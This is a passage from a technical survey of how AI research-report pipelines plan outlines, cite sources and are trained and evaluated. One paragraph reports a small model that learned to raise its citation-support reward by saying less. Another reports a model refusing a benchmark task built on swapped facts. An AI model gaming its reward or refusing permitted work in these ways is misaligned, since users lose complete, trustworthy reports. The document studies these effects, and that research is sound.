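STORM's soft metric can give a high score to an outline that shares no heading with the human article, because headings for the same topic usually resemble each other a little. Suppose both sets have 16 headings, about the FreshWiki average, and every pair of different headings has a similarity of 0.2. An outline with no matching headings then scores 89%. With a similarity of 0.1, it still scores 78%. In *RAPID*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the metric for this kind of inflation and attribute it to a lack of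 normalisation. They also object to its companion metric, *heading entity recall*, the share of names in the human headings that also appear in the outline. A heading such as "Background" contains no name, and some articles may have no names in their headings at all.

Gu and colleagues counted only identical section titles instead. With GPT-4o on a newer set of articles, STORM had a recall of 11% and their own planner, RAPID, had a recall of 23%. This measure is also biased, because RAPID shows the model outlines of similar Wikipedia articles, which makes the model more likely to pick the conventional title.

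A result from *DeFine* (2025) also suggests that soft recall is a poor measure of research. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia outlines scored 85.9% on FreshWiki, almost the same as STORM with GPT-3.5 (86.3%). Much of the score can apparently come from knowing what Wikipedia headings usually look like.

### What the research and the outline contributed

The table gives the FreshWiki results for outlines that GPT-4 wrote. In the version without conversations, the model asked the same total number of questions, but all at once, before reading any answers.

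| Method | Heading soft recall | Heading entity recall | Sources collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 87.7% | 34.8% | None |
| Outline after one search on the topic | 89.6% | 42.4% | Not reported |
| STORM | 92.7% | 45.9% | 99.8 |
| STORM without perspectives | 92.4% | 42.7% | 54.4 |
| STORM without conversations | 88.8% | 39.3% | 39.6 |

Conversations made a larger difference than perspectives. A model that read each answer before asking its next question found about two and a half times as many sources as one that asked all its questions at the start. Adding perspectives nearly doubled the number of sources but hardly changed soft recall, which may reflect the metric more than the perspectives. With the weaker GPT-3.5, searching once gave lower soft recall than not searching (73.6% against 80.2%). Shao and colleagues think the unorganised search results made outlining harder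 for that model.

The STORM paper also tested the outline stage by having the model write the whole article directly from the conversations. Entity recall, the share of names in the human article that also appear in the generated one, fell from 14.1% to 7.4%. But the model also stopped writing section by section with fresh sources for each, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the outline. A simpler program that outlines after one search and then searches again for every section scored 12.6%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from writing section by section from some outline, and only a little from STORM's more elaborate research. Length may also contribute, since longer articles have more room for names. The paper's text says that removing the outline made every score worse, but its results show the rating for organisation rising slightly, from 4.82 to 4.87 out of 5.

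### Unsupported sentences and the editors' verdict

STORM's citations had a recall of 84.8% and a precision of 85.2%, as judged by a small model, Mistral 7B-Instruct. One of the researchers then read all the sentences Mistral had marked as unsupported in 10 random articles. Some were false alarms or had no citation. The real errors fell into three groups, and the most common was *improper inferential linking*, in which STORM connects information that the sources don't. For example, an article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, stated that religion had remained the paramount aspect of life there, but cited a source about Hawaii that never mentions Lahaina.

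The other groups were inaccurate paraphrases and irrelevant sources. One article gave June 2020 as the completion date of the Crimean Bridge, but its source says only that the bridge opened to freight trains that month. Another cited a performance guide for a video game in an article about LK-99, a claimed superconductor. Invented facts were not the main problem. But the review covered only sentences that Mistral had rejected, so it can't show how many bad sentences Mistral had passed.

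Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also compared STORM with the simpler program that outlines after one search. They rated 20 pairs of articles on a seven-point scale, with two editors for each pair. STORM scored clearly higher on organisation (4.00 against 3.25). It also scored about 0.4 higher on both interest and coverage, but differences of that size could be chance in a study this small. Its verifiability score was no better (3.80 against 3.85), even though STORM is built to find more sources. The editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 comparisons. They didn't agree closely with each other, least of all about organisation.

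When editors preferred the simpler program, they often rated STORM's article as less verifiable. Their comments describe the same fault the citation review found. Eleven comments were about unrelated facts or sources, such as a long digression on the rock band KISS in an article about an Australian football final. With more sources, a model has more facts to connect, including unrelated ones.

In another 12 comments, editors complained of emotional or biased language. One editor counted the word "significant" 17 times in the Lahaina article. Another objected to a sentence about a film festival that highlighted "the power of stories", but admitted that "technically the source says that". An entailment check would pass this sentence because the promotional tone came from the source. The editors all agreed that STORM would help them prepare to write, a more modest use than publishing its articles.

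### Section order and dependencies

STORM's outline lists sections in order but doesn't record which ones rely on others. *SurveyWeave* similarly notes that people read a survey's sections in sequence, even though a classification of a field has no natural order. The SurveyWeave program first writes reports on the field's main concepts and disputed boundaries, then generates several outlines, each organised by a different dimension, such as methodology or successive generations of techniques.

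Gu and colleagues add a *plan graph*. For each top-level section, the model lists the sections that must be written before it. In their plan for an article on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, "Algorithm" comes before "Limitations", because explaining where the method fails depends on how it works. The program sorts the graph so that every section comes after those it depends on, and gives the writing model the earlier text. GPT-4o's plans averaged 8.4 sections and 11.9 dependencies. If each section depended only on the one before it, the average would be 7.4 dependencies, so the plans also include links between sections that aren't adjacent.

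Without the plan, the program wrote all the sections in parallel. The average number of claims per article fell from 448 to 365, and the share that an automated fact-checker accepted fell from 48.8% to 45.0%. A model's rating for organisation fell from 4.61 to 4.47 out of 5. This is weak evidence, because such ratings correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings on 20 articles. Gu and colleagues also saw more repetition, because the program tried to cover several aspects of the topic in each section separately.

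This shows that writing sections in isolation is worse, but not that the graph is necessary, because it wasn't compared with a program that writes the sections in outline order and shows the model everything written so far. If that program did as well, the graph would still save time by letting unrelated sections be written in parallel, but it wouldn't explain the better articles.

RAPID also searches for the topic before planning. STORM once mistook the album *Vultures 1* for a topic about birds and wasted its whole conversation stage on animal-related perspectives. In a comparison by 10 volunteers, RAPID won 27 of 40 votes against STORM, with its largest advantage in relevance. Getting the topic right contributed to this result, and better order may have too.

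### Outlines that change during the work

A planner that fixes its outline early has to rely on the model's training or on the results of a first search. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses search results to revise the outline and the outline to guide further searches. At each step the planner can search, rewrite the outline or stop. It receives only short summaries of the pages it finds. Quotations and data from those pages go into a store of numbered items, and the planner puts the item numbers beside the outline's headings. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks, it averaged about 16 search steps, 112 saved pages and a little over two rounds of work on the outline.

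To measure the effect of revision, Li and colleagues took the tasks in which the planner had gone through three rounds and wrote a report from each version of the outline. The benchmark's judge, a language model, rated the reports from the third version about two points higher than those from the first for both comprehensiveness and insight. Leading systems at the time scored between about 44 and 51 overall on this benchmark, so two points is a useful gain. But the later outlines were also based on more evidence, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of rewriting the outline from the benefit of searching for longer.

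*AgentCPM-Report* (AgentCPM Team, 2026) goes further by letting the outline grow during drafting. The program begins with top-level headings and a short note on what each section should do. After writing a full draft, the model reads it and picks the section that most needs more depth. It divides that section into subsections, searches again and writes them. It repeats this until it decides to stop. The rationale is that a gap in reasoning may become visible only when someone tries to write the argument down.

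With the same large model, Qwen3-235B, this method scored 50.7 overall on DeepResearch Bench, while making a detailed plan and then writing from it scored 49.9. The method's insight score was 1.2 points higher. Differences between runs could account for some of these small gains, and the comparison doesn't measure citations. The gains were larger when the researchers forced a trained eight-billion-parameter model to expand its outline a set number of times. Comprehensiveness and insight rose by nearly six points as the number of expansions increased, and performance levelled off at around nine expansions.

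The large models that the team used as teachers tended to keep expanding a draft indefinitely or stop at arbitrary points. The researchers therefore made them expand too far, selected the best intermediate draft and trained the small model to stop there. Further training roughly doubled the number of expansions and raised the number of third-level subsections from about 5 to 17 per report. A judge that rewards depth may rate the extra subsections more highly than a reader would. Some of STORM's editors had already complained of too many headings, and readability remained the lowest of the small model's four component scores.

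### Plans for text and images

*Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends planning to reports with charts and diagrams. The planner gives each section a general description and a checklist of facts and arguments to cover. The program then searches separately for text and images. A filter keeps passages relevant to the section and images that convey information, which should exclude decorative photographs. The writer works from text descriptions of the images and decides where to insert them.

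Ye and colleagues also adapted STORM to retrieve images and compared it with Deep-Reporter, running both with Qwen3-32B on the same sources. Deep-Reporter scored 27.2 overall, against 15.6 for the adapted STORM. It followed the section plans more closely and produced a more coherent report. The researchers tested removing the filter and the running summary of earlier sections, but not the planner, so it is unknown how much the checklists contribute.

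A plan for images also doesn't ensure that the writer will use them well. Before extra training, Deep-Reporter with Qwen3-32B used an average of two images per report, and only a fifth of them matched the evidence that annotators had selected. Training on examples of good choices raised the average to 7.6 images and the share that matched to 41%.

### Checking an outline before drafting

An outline is much shorter than a report, so correcting a mistake there is cheap. *Nomad* (2026) calls outline generation the "highest-leverage step for report quality". Suppose the hospital pipeline from the earlier example produces this outline:

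1. Change in nurse numbers, 2024–2025 (records 1 and 2)
2. How low pay drove nurses away (record 3)
3. Effects on waiting times (no records)
4. The nursing workforce since 2024 (records 1 and 2)

Only the first section is ready to write. Four checks would find the problems in the other sections, but the experiments described above support only one of those checks.

| Check | How it could work | Evidence |
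|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each heading | Look up the record numbers, then judge whether each record bears on the heading | Tested as part of a pipeline |
| Unproved premises | Write out what the heading assumes and check it against the records | Proposed |
| Sections without evidence | Count the records under each heading | Proposed |
| Duplicated remits | Compare section descriptions and record lists | Proposed, though some outline rubrics include it |

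**Evidence for each heading.** Matching evidence to sections before writing helps. When Li and colleagues gave the writer only the items listed by number beside the section's heading, instead of all the collected evidence, citation accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.4%. In *Deep-Reporter*, filtering the evidence for each section halved the number of candidates, and removing the filter lowered the overall score from 27.2 to 23.3 with untrained Qwen3-32B. But the benefit depends on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, WebWeaver's citation accuracy was only 25% until the researchers trained the model for the task.

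These experiments test the planner and writer together, so they don't show how reliably a check can find a bad match between a heading and its records. Li and colleagues came closer by asking GPT-4.1 mini to rate the outlines themselves. Its rating for "support" rose from 51.2 to 73.6 over three rounds on DeepResearchGym, a set of questions from ordinary users. But the model read only the question and the outline, so it couldn't check what the sources said. It had to give zero to any outline without source addresses, so a planner could raise its score by adding plausible references. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) uses a similar support criterion to help decide when an outline is good enough to stop working on it.

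Source numbers beside a heading can also be too coarse. One of WebWeaver's outlines, on Parkinson's disease, has four source numbers beside a heading about the expected outcomes of brain surgery. The outline lists a 32% improvement in movement symptoms and a reduction in medication of up to 48% below that heading, but doesn't show which source gives which figure. An outline that already contains figures needs a citation for each one.

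An outline heading can assume something the sources don't support. Under the second hospital heading, the writer has to explain how low pay drove nurses away, which assumes that it did. The writer will then look for ways to connect pay with the fall in numbers, and improper links of this kind were common in STORM's articles. A model can check the heading by rewriting it as the claim "low pay drove nurses away" and testing whether record 3 entails it, which it doesn't. "Reasons nurses gave for leaving" also assumes too much, because the record doesn't show that the people who left were nurses, so a safe heading is "Reasons staff gave for leaving".

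Existing rubrics cover part of this. Those used by WebWeaver's judge and in *A Tale of Two Graphs* both include neutral headings and room for counter-evidence, but a general balance score doesn't identify a false premise. The AgentCPM Team rewarded its model during training for plans whose content was "real and reliable", but didn't report the separate effect of this reward.

**Sections without evidence.** A program can find the empty third section by counting the sources for each section. Deciding what to do next is harder, because either the section doesn't belong in the report or the search missed something. The pipeline should first search for waiting times, since dropping the section straight away would hide a possible gap in the research. If it still finds nothing, it can drop the section or tell the reader that the database has no relevant records. RAPID lets a model add or delete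 sections after seeing the titles of the retrieved sources, but Gu and colleagues didn't test this step separately.

A section can also have records attached but lack the evidence it needs. *Nomad* gives every section a type, such as "Measurement" for one that reports scores across categories. A program could flag any measurement section whose attached records contain no figures.

**Overlapping sections.** The first and fourth hospital sections have different titles but the same records and almost the same subject. The counting formula from heading soft recall could flag such pairs, since similar headings reduce each other's count. It would work better on section descriptions than on titles, which are often too short to show an overlap. Two sections can legitimately share a source, so matching record lists are only a reason to check further.

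*DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) marks down outlines with redundant or misplaced subtopics, and AgentCPM-Report instructs its model to stop expanding if new subsections would repeat others. Other benchmarks judge structure more generally. *SurveyEval* (2025) has a model rate an outline's coherence without reference material, and *SurveyBench* (2025) assesses coverage, relevance and hierarchy. A single score for the outline is useful for comparing planners but doesn't identify which two sections to merge.

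A researcher could easily test the three proposed checks by inserting false premises, empty sections and duplicates into sound outlines, then counting how many of these faults each check finds and how many good headings it wrongly flags. Plans that drift from the user's question or ignore contradictions between records would need separate tests. If the outline grows during drafting, as in AgentCPM-Report, the pipeline has to repeat the checks after every expansion, because most of the headings don't exist when writing begins.

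## Experiments on drafting sections with citations

Once a model has an outline and the records for each heading, it drafts the text, giving each claim its wording and usually its citation. Some pipelines just ask the model to cite its sources, while others use a program for part of the citing. A program can rule out some errors, such as citations to records that don't exist, but it can't ensure that a cited record supports the sentence.

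### Instructing the model to cite

The simplest method is to number the retrieved passages, put them in the prompt and tell the model to cite them. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2023 with ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions from three datasets. The basic prompt contained five 100-word passages and two worked examples. With this prompt, ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ambiguous factual questions. Both scores were about 50% on "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, which are closer to what a report has to answer, and about 21% on questions that ask for a list.

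Current models are much stronger, so these scores are outdated, but ALCE itself has remained in use. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that reused it as a benchmark.

Instructions don't guarantee good citations, so Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On a sample of factual answers that people also judged, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from using the same score to choose the answers and to evaluate them.

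When ChatGPT wrote from summaries of ten passages instead of the full text of five, its factual answers became slightly more complete, but its citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9%.

### Closed lists and exact positions

A program can stop a model from inventing sources by accepting only identifiers from a closed list. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model reads a passage from a published paper and can take up to five actions to find the work that the passage cites. It must answer with a paper that it has already retrieved and that exists in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic literature.

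In the hospital example, a closed list would block the invented "Record 4, workforce audit", but it would still let the model cite record 3, the line about pay, for the fall in nurse numbers. A shorter list gives the model fewer chances to make this mistake. *ViDR* (2026), like WebWeaver, gives the writing model only the items that the outline cites for that section, so the quality of the section is limited by the outline's choice of evidence.

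A valid identifier may point to a 300-page document, so some interfaces also return the exact position of the cited text. For plain-text documents, Anthropic's Citations API gives the cited text and its start and end character positions. If record 3 reads "38% of leavers named pay as a reason", a citation that starts at character 0 and stops before character 14 picks out "38% of leavers". Because software copies those words from the file, the model can't misquote them in the citation.

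This guarantees that the words exist at that place in that version of the document, but not that they support the sentence. If someone edits the document, the positions may point to different words, so the pipeline has to keep the version it used.

### Training a model to cite sentences

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, numbered every sentence of a long document and trained models to cite ranges such as 6–8 as they wrote. Few suitable training examples existed, so the researchers generated them in four steps:

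1. A model called GLM-4 reads a document, makes up a question about it and writes an answer.
2. A program uses each sentence of the answer to retrieve short chunks of the document, and the model adds citations to the relevant chunks.
3. The model picks out the supporting sentences around each cited chunk, or reports that there are none.
4. A filter discards the example if fewer than 20% of the answer's statements have a citation.

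This produced 44,600 examples. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. They combined citation precision and recall into an *F1 score*, which is high only if both are high. LongCite-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, scored 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 19.7 for an ordinary chat model of the same size and family. Its citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o's. Human judges ranked three of the models in the same order as GPT-4o did.

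Training with citations also improved the answers, which scored 7 to 9% higher than those from models trained on the same questions without citations. Comparing the two sets of answers, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained without citations relied too much on the beginning of the document. They suggest that the citation numbers show a model which parts it has already covered.

The scoring gives an uncited statement full marks if the judge considers it an introduction, a transition, or a summary of or inference from earlier text. This gap matters for reports because an inference can easily go beyond the evidence. The most common real error in STORM's articles was connecting facts that the sources don't connect.

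### Choosing quotations before writing

Another approach is to choose the evidence first and write each sentence from it. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies relevant passages from the sources. A program searches for each passage in the original text and discards any that it can't find. The model then groups the passages, one group per planned sentence, and writes a sentence from each group. The passages in the group become that sentence's citation.

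The researchers ran this method on Google's Gemini and compared it with ALCE-style prompting, which cites whole documents. The version that human judges rated planned and wrote all the sentences in a single call. The method worked better for answering questions than for summarising several news articles.

| | Questions: whole documents | Questions: quotations first | Summaries: whole documents | Summaries: quotations first |
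|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported, according to people | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Average length of cited text, in tokens | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Time to check an output | 59 seconds | 35 seconds | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

The lower support for summaries is less serious than it looks. The comparison favors whole documents because they contain more text that might support a sentence. Of 109 sentences that judges marked as unsupported, 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the source sentence that contained the quotation or in the one next to it. The model had access to that surrounding text while writing and sometimes used it without citing it.

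*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) also found that choosing quotations first gives a citation precision of 95 to 100%. But the share of text that the citations supported tended to fall as the writing moved further from the original wording. That share was lower still for two systems that added citations after writing the text, at 43.4% for one built on GPT-4 and 15.0% for Gemini.

The string search guarantees that every quotation is genuine, but the model can still quote record 3 accurately and then write that pay caused the fall in nurse numbers.

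### Citing while writing or afterwards

A pipeline can also let the model write first and look for sources later. Gao and colleagues tried an extreme version in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a program attached the closest passage to each sentence. On factual questions, these answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as answers written from passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Many correct sentences didn't resemble any retrieved passage.

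*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more broadly, mostly using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. *Coverage* is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. *Correctness* is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured against the reference citations. The figures for ALCE come from the most elaborate method of each type.

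| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but only FEVER clearly shows one. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards was better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness hardly differed. The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile. An F1 score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet coverage, which has almost the same definition as recall, was 27%. Coverage and F1 must have been calculated from different counts.

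Human judges also preferred adding citations after writing, finding every claim supported in 78% of those responses, compared with 69% when the model cited while writing. However, 37% of the responses with citations added afterwards, and 41% of the others, contained a citation that was invented or outside the reference collection. Limiting the model to a closed list of sources would have blocked the invented citations.

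*LongCite* contains a better-controlled comparison, because GLM-4 did all the writing and citing, and the results show a trade-off between citation quality and answer quality. When GLM-4 read the whole document and cited sentences as it wrote, its citation F1 was 65.4 and its answers scored 95% as well as answers written without citations. When it wrote from retrieved sentences alone, citation F1 rose to 79.1, but answer quality fell to 79% of the same baseline. Adding citations after writing left the answers unchanged and gave an F1 from 47.3 to 65.8, depending on the method.

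These results conflict with those of Saxena and colleagues partly because the studies measured different things. GPT-4o judged whether GLM-4's citations supported its statements, whereas Saxena and colleagues looked for matches with a reference list. Their methods also differed in more than timing, since the later citations on ALCE came from a method that searches repeatedly and verifies what it attaches. On FEVER, search alone raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

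*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested replacing the citations in a finished draft. Across 63 tasks, precision rose from 0.698 to 0.765, but the share of relevant papers cited fell from 0.385 to 0.275. In separate, longer runs, the search found only 43% of the relevant papers and the writer cited more than 90% of those, so most of the uncited relevant papers were ones the search hadn't found.

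Citing while writing looks safer for a report, because a sentence written without a source may turn out to have no source that supports it. A pipeline that adds citations afterwards, as DeepWriter does, needs a way to return no citation instead of the nearest match. The third step of LongCite's data generation has one.

### Correct citations to unused sources

A citation can support a sentence even if the model never used the source to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. If it writes "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cites a document with the same answer, the citation is *correct* but not *faithful*. A faithful citation must also have affected what the model wrote, so adding citations in a separate step is unfaithful by design. The researchers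 call answering first and finding support later *post-rationalization*.

The text looks identical in either case, so Wallat and colleagues tested for the difference by planting phrases. They took short phrases that Command-R+, a model trained to answer with citations, had cited in its answers to real questions. They added each phrase to a different document without any of the surrounding facts, then asked the question again. The phrase "Emperor penguin", for example, might now appear at the end of an unrelated page. In the 63 to 70% of cases where the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document this often:

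- 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random
- 57% if the document was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before
- 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The model apparently often attached citations by matching words in documents that looked relevant. The test measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, so it doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also covered only one model and didn't examine the model's internal workings.

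A reader who only wants to verify a claim can use a correct citation even if it isn't faithful. Faithfulness matters more when the database changes or disagrees with what the model learned in training. Suppose a model learned in training that the hospital had 412 nurses in 2024, and it cites record 1 because the numbers match. If the hospital corrects the record to 402, the model may still write 412. A pipeline's designer can test for this by changing the number in a copy of the database and having the model draft the section again. If the new draft still gives the old number, the model wasn't relying on the record.

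### Writing only from supplied claims

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested writing without search. Models were given a list of short, clear claims and asked to write a text containing all of them and no others. In a second version, the models could leave claims out but still couldn't add any. The benchmark has about 1,200 examples across eight tasks.

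When GPT-4o had to include all the claims, its F1 score was 90.5%, but only 27.9% of its outputs had no omissions or additions. When it could leave claims out, 67.7% of its outputs had no additions. It got fewer outputs completely right when the texts were longer. On biographies with about 20 claims, it scored 94.0% and got 27.0% of the outputs completely right. On biographies with about 50 claims, it scored 91.9% but got only 7.7% completely right.

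He and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model for the task. They removed some claims from a list and had the model write a text from the shorter list. They then trained the model to prefer whichever text matched the list in its prompt. Its average F1 rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, about the same as GPT-4o's. When it wrote from claims in retrieved Wikipedia passages, it included 61.5% of the expected answers, up from 52.5%.

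One of the eight tasks resembles the changed-record test. The researchers swapped famous people's names in both the instructions and the claims, crediting Oscar Wilde, for example, with discovering quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0% to 74.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1% to 1.0%, largely because it refused to write something false. Refusing is sensible for a claim like this, but a report writer also has to accept surprising records that are true.

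These models are old now, and the task is stricter than most reports require because each claim in the text must mean the same as a claim on the list. If the list has only the number of nurses before and after, 412 and 371, writing that the number fell by 10% would count as an addition. The pipeline would have to calculate the percentage beforehand and put it on the list.

### Placeholders for figures

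A program, rather than the model, can insert figures from a database. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this method SymGen in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. The model receives data with named fields and writes a placeholder wherever a value should appear. Code then replaces each placeholder with the value from its field and keeps a link to that field. Placeholders can also contain calculations.

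For the hospital, the model might write:

> Nurse numbers fell from {nurses_2024} to {nurses_2025}, a drop of {100 × (nurses_2024 − nurses_2025) / nurses_2024}%.

The code turns this into a drop from 412 to 371, or 10% after rounding. If the hospital later corrects the second figure to 391, the percentage automatically changes to 5%. But the word "fell" doesn't update, so a correction to 421 would produce a sentence in which nurse numbers fall from 412 to 421.

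Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of basketball games, which contain many similar numbers. In a sample of 20 games, more than 99% of the placeholders referred to the right field. Searching the data for matching values after the text was written linked only 35 to 46% of values correctly, partly because the same number can appear in several fields. Adding citations after writing is therefore especially risky for figures. In the larger tests of text quality, up to 4% of outputs contained a placeholder that the code couldn't fill, but a program can easily detect these placeholders.

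The links also helped people check the summaries faster. In a study, 60 participants each checked four summaries, two of which had links showing where the numbers came from. With the links, participants took 20% less time on average but were no better at spotting errors. The researchers had planted errors by replacing a reference with one to a different field whose value was within two units of the original, so the link still worked and participants had to notice that it led to the wrong field.

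The hospital records show which faults a placeholder prevents.

| Fault | Example | Does a placeholder prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | The draft says 317 instead of 371 | Yes |
| Arithmetic error | The draft gives the drop as 12% | Yes, if code does the calculation |
| Wrong query | The 2025 query counts full-time equivalents, but the 2024 query counts people | No |
| Wrong interpretation | The draft adds "because of pay" | No |
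| Wrong record | A clerk typed 371 instead of 391 | No |

If the query is wrong, the code inserts the wrong value and links it to a real record. The link helps readers catch the error only if it also shows the query, the unit and the date. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a correct reference can still be false.

A placeholder also needs a value to refer to. In *EvidFuse* (2026), a system for data reports, the writing model can request a new analysis or chart while it drafts, so it isn't limited to the figures the pipeline prepared in advance. However, each new request could introduce a wrong query.

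### Two drafting workflows

*EviReport* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a workflow for reports full of data and charts. The program divides its documents into small units of evidence traceable to their sources. For each part of the outline, the model extracts verifiable facts and writes only from them. It then searches again for anything missing and adds what it finds.

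On eight topics, EviReport covered 2.16 times as many of the expected facts as strong competing systems. Its factual accuracy was 8.9 points higher, and its coverage of expected images was 34 points higher. The comparison covers the whole workflow, including a different way of organising evidence and planning the report, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extracting facts first. The size of the gains is also uncertain because there were only eight topics.

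The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca built a pipeline that drafts technical reports on health-economic models, the spreadsheets that companies use to show whether a treatment is worth its cost. Verhoek, Serip and Zhang presented it at a conference in November 2026 in *An End-to-End LLM Pipeline for Health Economic Technical Reports*. The pipeline first checks whether the company has the right to process each source with AI. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude then extracts inputs, methods and results from the spreadsheet and drafts the report. It writes each citation as a marker that matches an entry in a separate reference file, and flags every AI-generated field in that file for a person to check.

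Verhoek and colleagues tested the pipeline on six models. Each report took 1.5 to 8 hours and cost $2 to $7, compared with 5 to 15 days of expert work. The first four reports received 13 to 17 comments each from expert reviewers. After the team improved the prompts and switched to Claude Opus 4.6, the last two received none. Two reports are too few to show that the problems have gone, and because the model also changed, it is hard to tell whether the better prompts helped.

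The results support a narrower claim than the "hallucination-free citations" in the title. Every reference file opened without errors, and every marker had an entry, but the details in those entries were only 85 to 90% accurate on the first attempt. A program that checks whether a reference file is well formed won't catch a wrong year or author. The results also don't include a test of whether the cited sources support the sentences that cite them.

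### Rewarding citations in training

Several projects in 2026 used *reinforcement learning* to train models to cite sources. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The result depends heavily on the scoring criteria.

*ATTRICITE* uses the simplest kind of reward. The model makes eight attempts to find the paper that a passage cites, and an attempt earns a reward only if it picks the same paper as the original author. This is easy to check, but every other paper counts as wrong, even if it would support the passage equally well.

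*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains deep research agents with a citation reward that is 60% citation F1 and 40% correct formatting. A judge model decides whether a source supports each statement, and its instructions allow the top rating if the source supports "most information in the statement". This standard is looser than entailment, so it could reward a sentence that is accurate except for an unsupported cause at the end.

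A model might also learn to cite well and answer badly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) prevents this by giving credit for citations only when the final answer is correct:

reward = (1 − α)·A + α·A·C

Here A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the citation-based score between 0 and 1, and α sets how much the citations count. If A is 0, the whole reward is 0. This reward works for questions with a known answer, but a long report doesn't have a single correct answer.

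*FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for identifying its own citation errors and for improving on its first attempt. Rewarding improvement alone would encourage poor first attempts, so *FineRef* also rewards the quality of the first attempt.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on side effects. The researchers first rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, only when every sentence in its answer had support. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the model had learned to avoid unsupported claims by saying less. The average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and the score for how much of the required content the answers covered fell from 0.459 to 0.334.

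A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the improvement could come from making fewer claims, even if each claim is no more reliable. If each of 16 claims is supported with the same probability, independently of the others, a 21.4% chance that all are supported implies about 91% per claim. At that rate, 32% of answers with 11.7 claims would be fully supported.

When trained to maximize coverage alone, by contrast, the model made 36 claims per answer, and only 9.7% of answers were fully supported. A mixed reward gave the best balance. Full support counted for 50% of it, coverage for 40% and a comparison with the original model's answer for 10%. With this reward, 27.3% of answers were fully supported and the coverage score was 0.499, both better than before training. A second model showed a similar pattern.

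Other work on training report-writing systems leaves citations out of its main results. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected experts' preferences between pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions and used them to create grading criteria for training. They measured the trained systems on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and following instructions, all of which can improve while a report's citations stay the same or get worse.

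### When the database is silent

Sometimes the database has nothing on a subject in the outline, such as waiting times at the hospital. The writing model can leave the subject out, write that there are no records, or fill the gap from memory or from loosely related records. Current systems give the model quite different instructions for this case.

In *VeriTrace* (2026), the planner has to skip sections with too little evidence. This avoids padding, but a reader won't know that anything is missing. *ViDR* marks gaps in the outline and doesn't fill them with unrelated material. *EviReport* runs new searches when evidence is missing.

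A length requirement can push a model to pad a report or go beyond its sources. In *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark for the logical quality of reports, the writing prompt requires at least 3,000 words in English and invites the model to use its own expertise alongside the retrieved documents. The prompt also includes instructions for handling insufficient evidence and forbids invented facts and citations. But if the documents support only 800 words, the model can't reach 3,000 without repeating itself or adding material that they don't contain.

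These rules describe what the designers want, and a model may not follow them. The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that training can shift a model towards leaving things out or towards adding unsupported detail, but it didn't test empty databases. A direct test would be to remove all the records for one heading, such as waiting times, and run the pipeline again. The draft should then state that the database has no records on waiting times, and the log should include a search for them.

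## Tests of sentence-level checkers against human judgment

A drafted sentence with a valid citation can still claim more than its source supports, and the checker has to find such sentences. Researchers test checkers by comparing their verdicts with people's. Poor agreement may mean that the checker is bad, but it can also occur because a sentence makes no sense on its own or because a person misread the source.

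### From sentence to verdict

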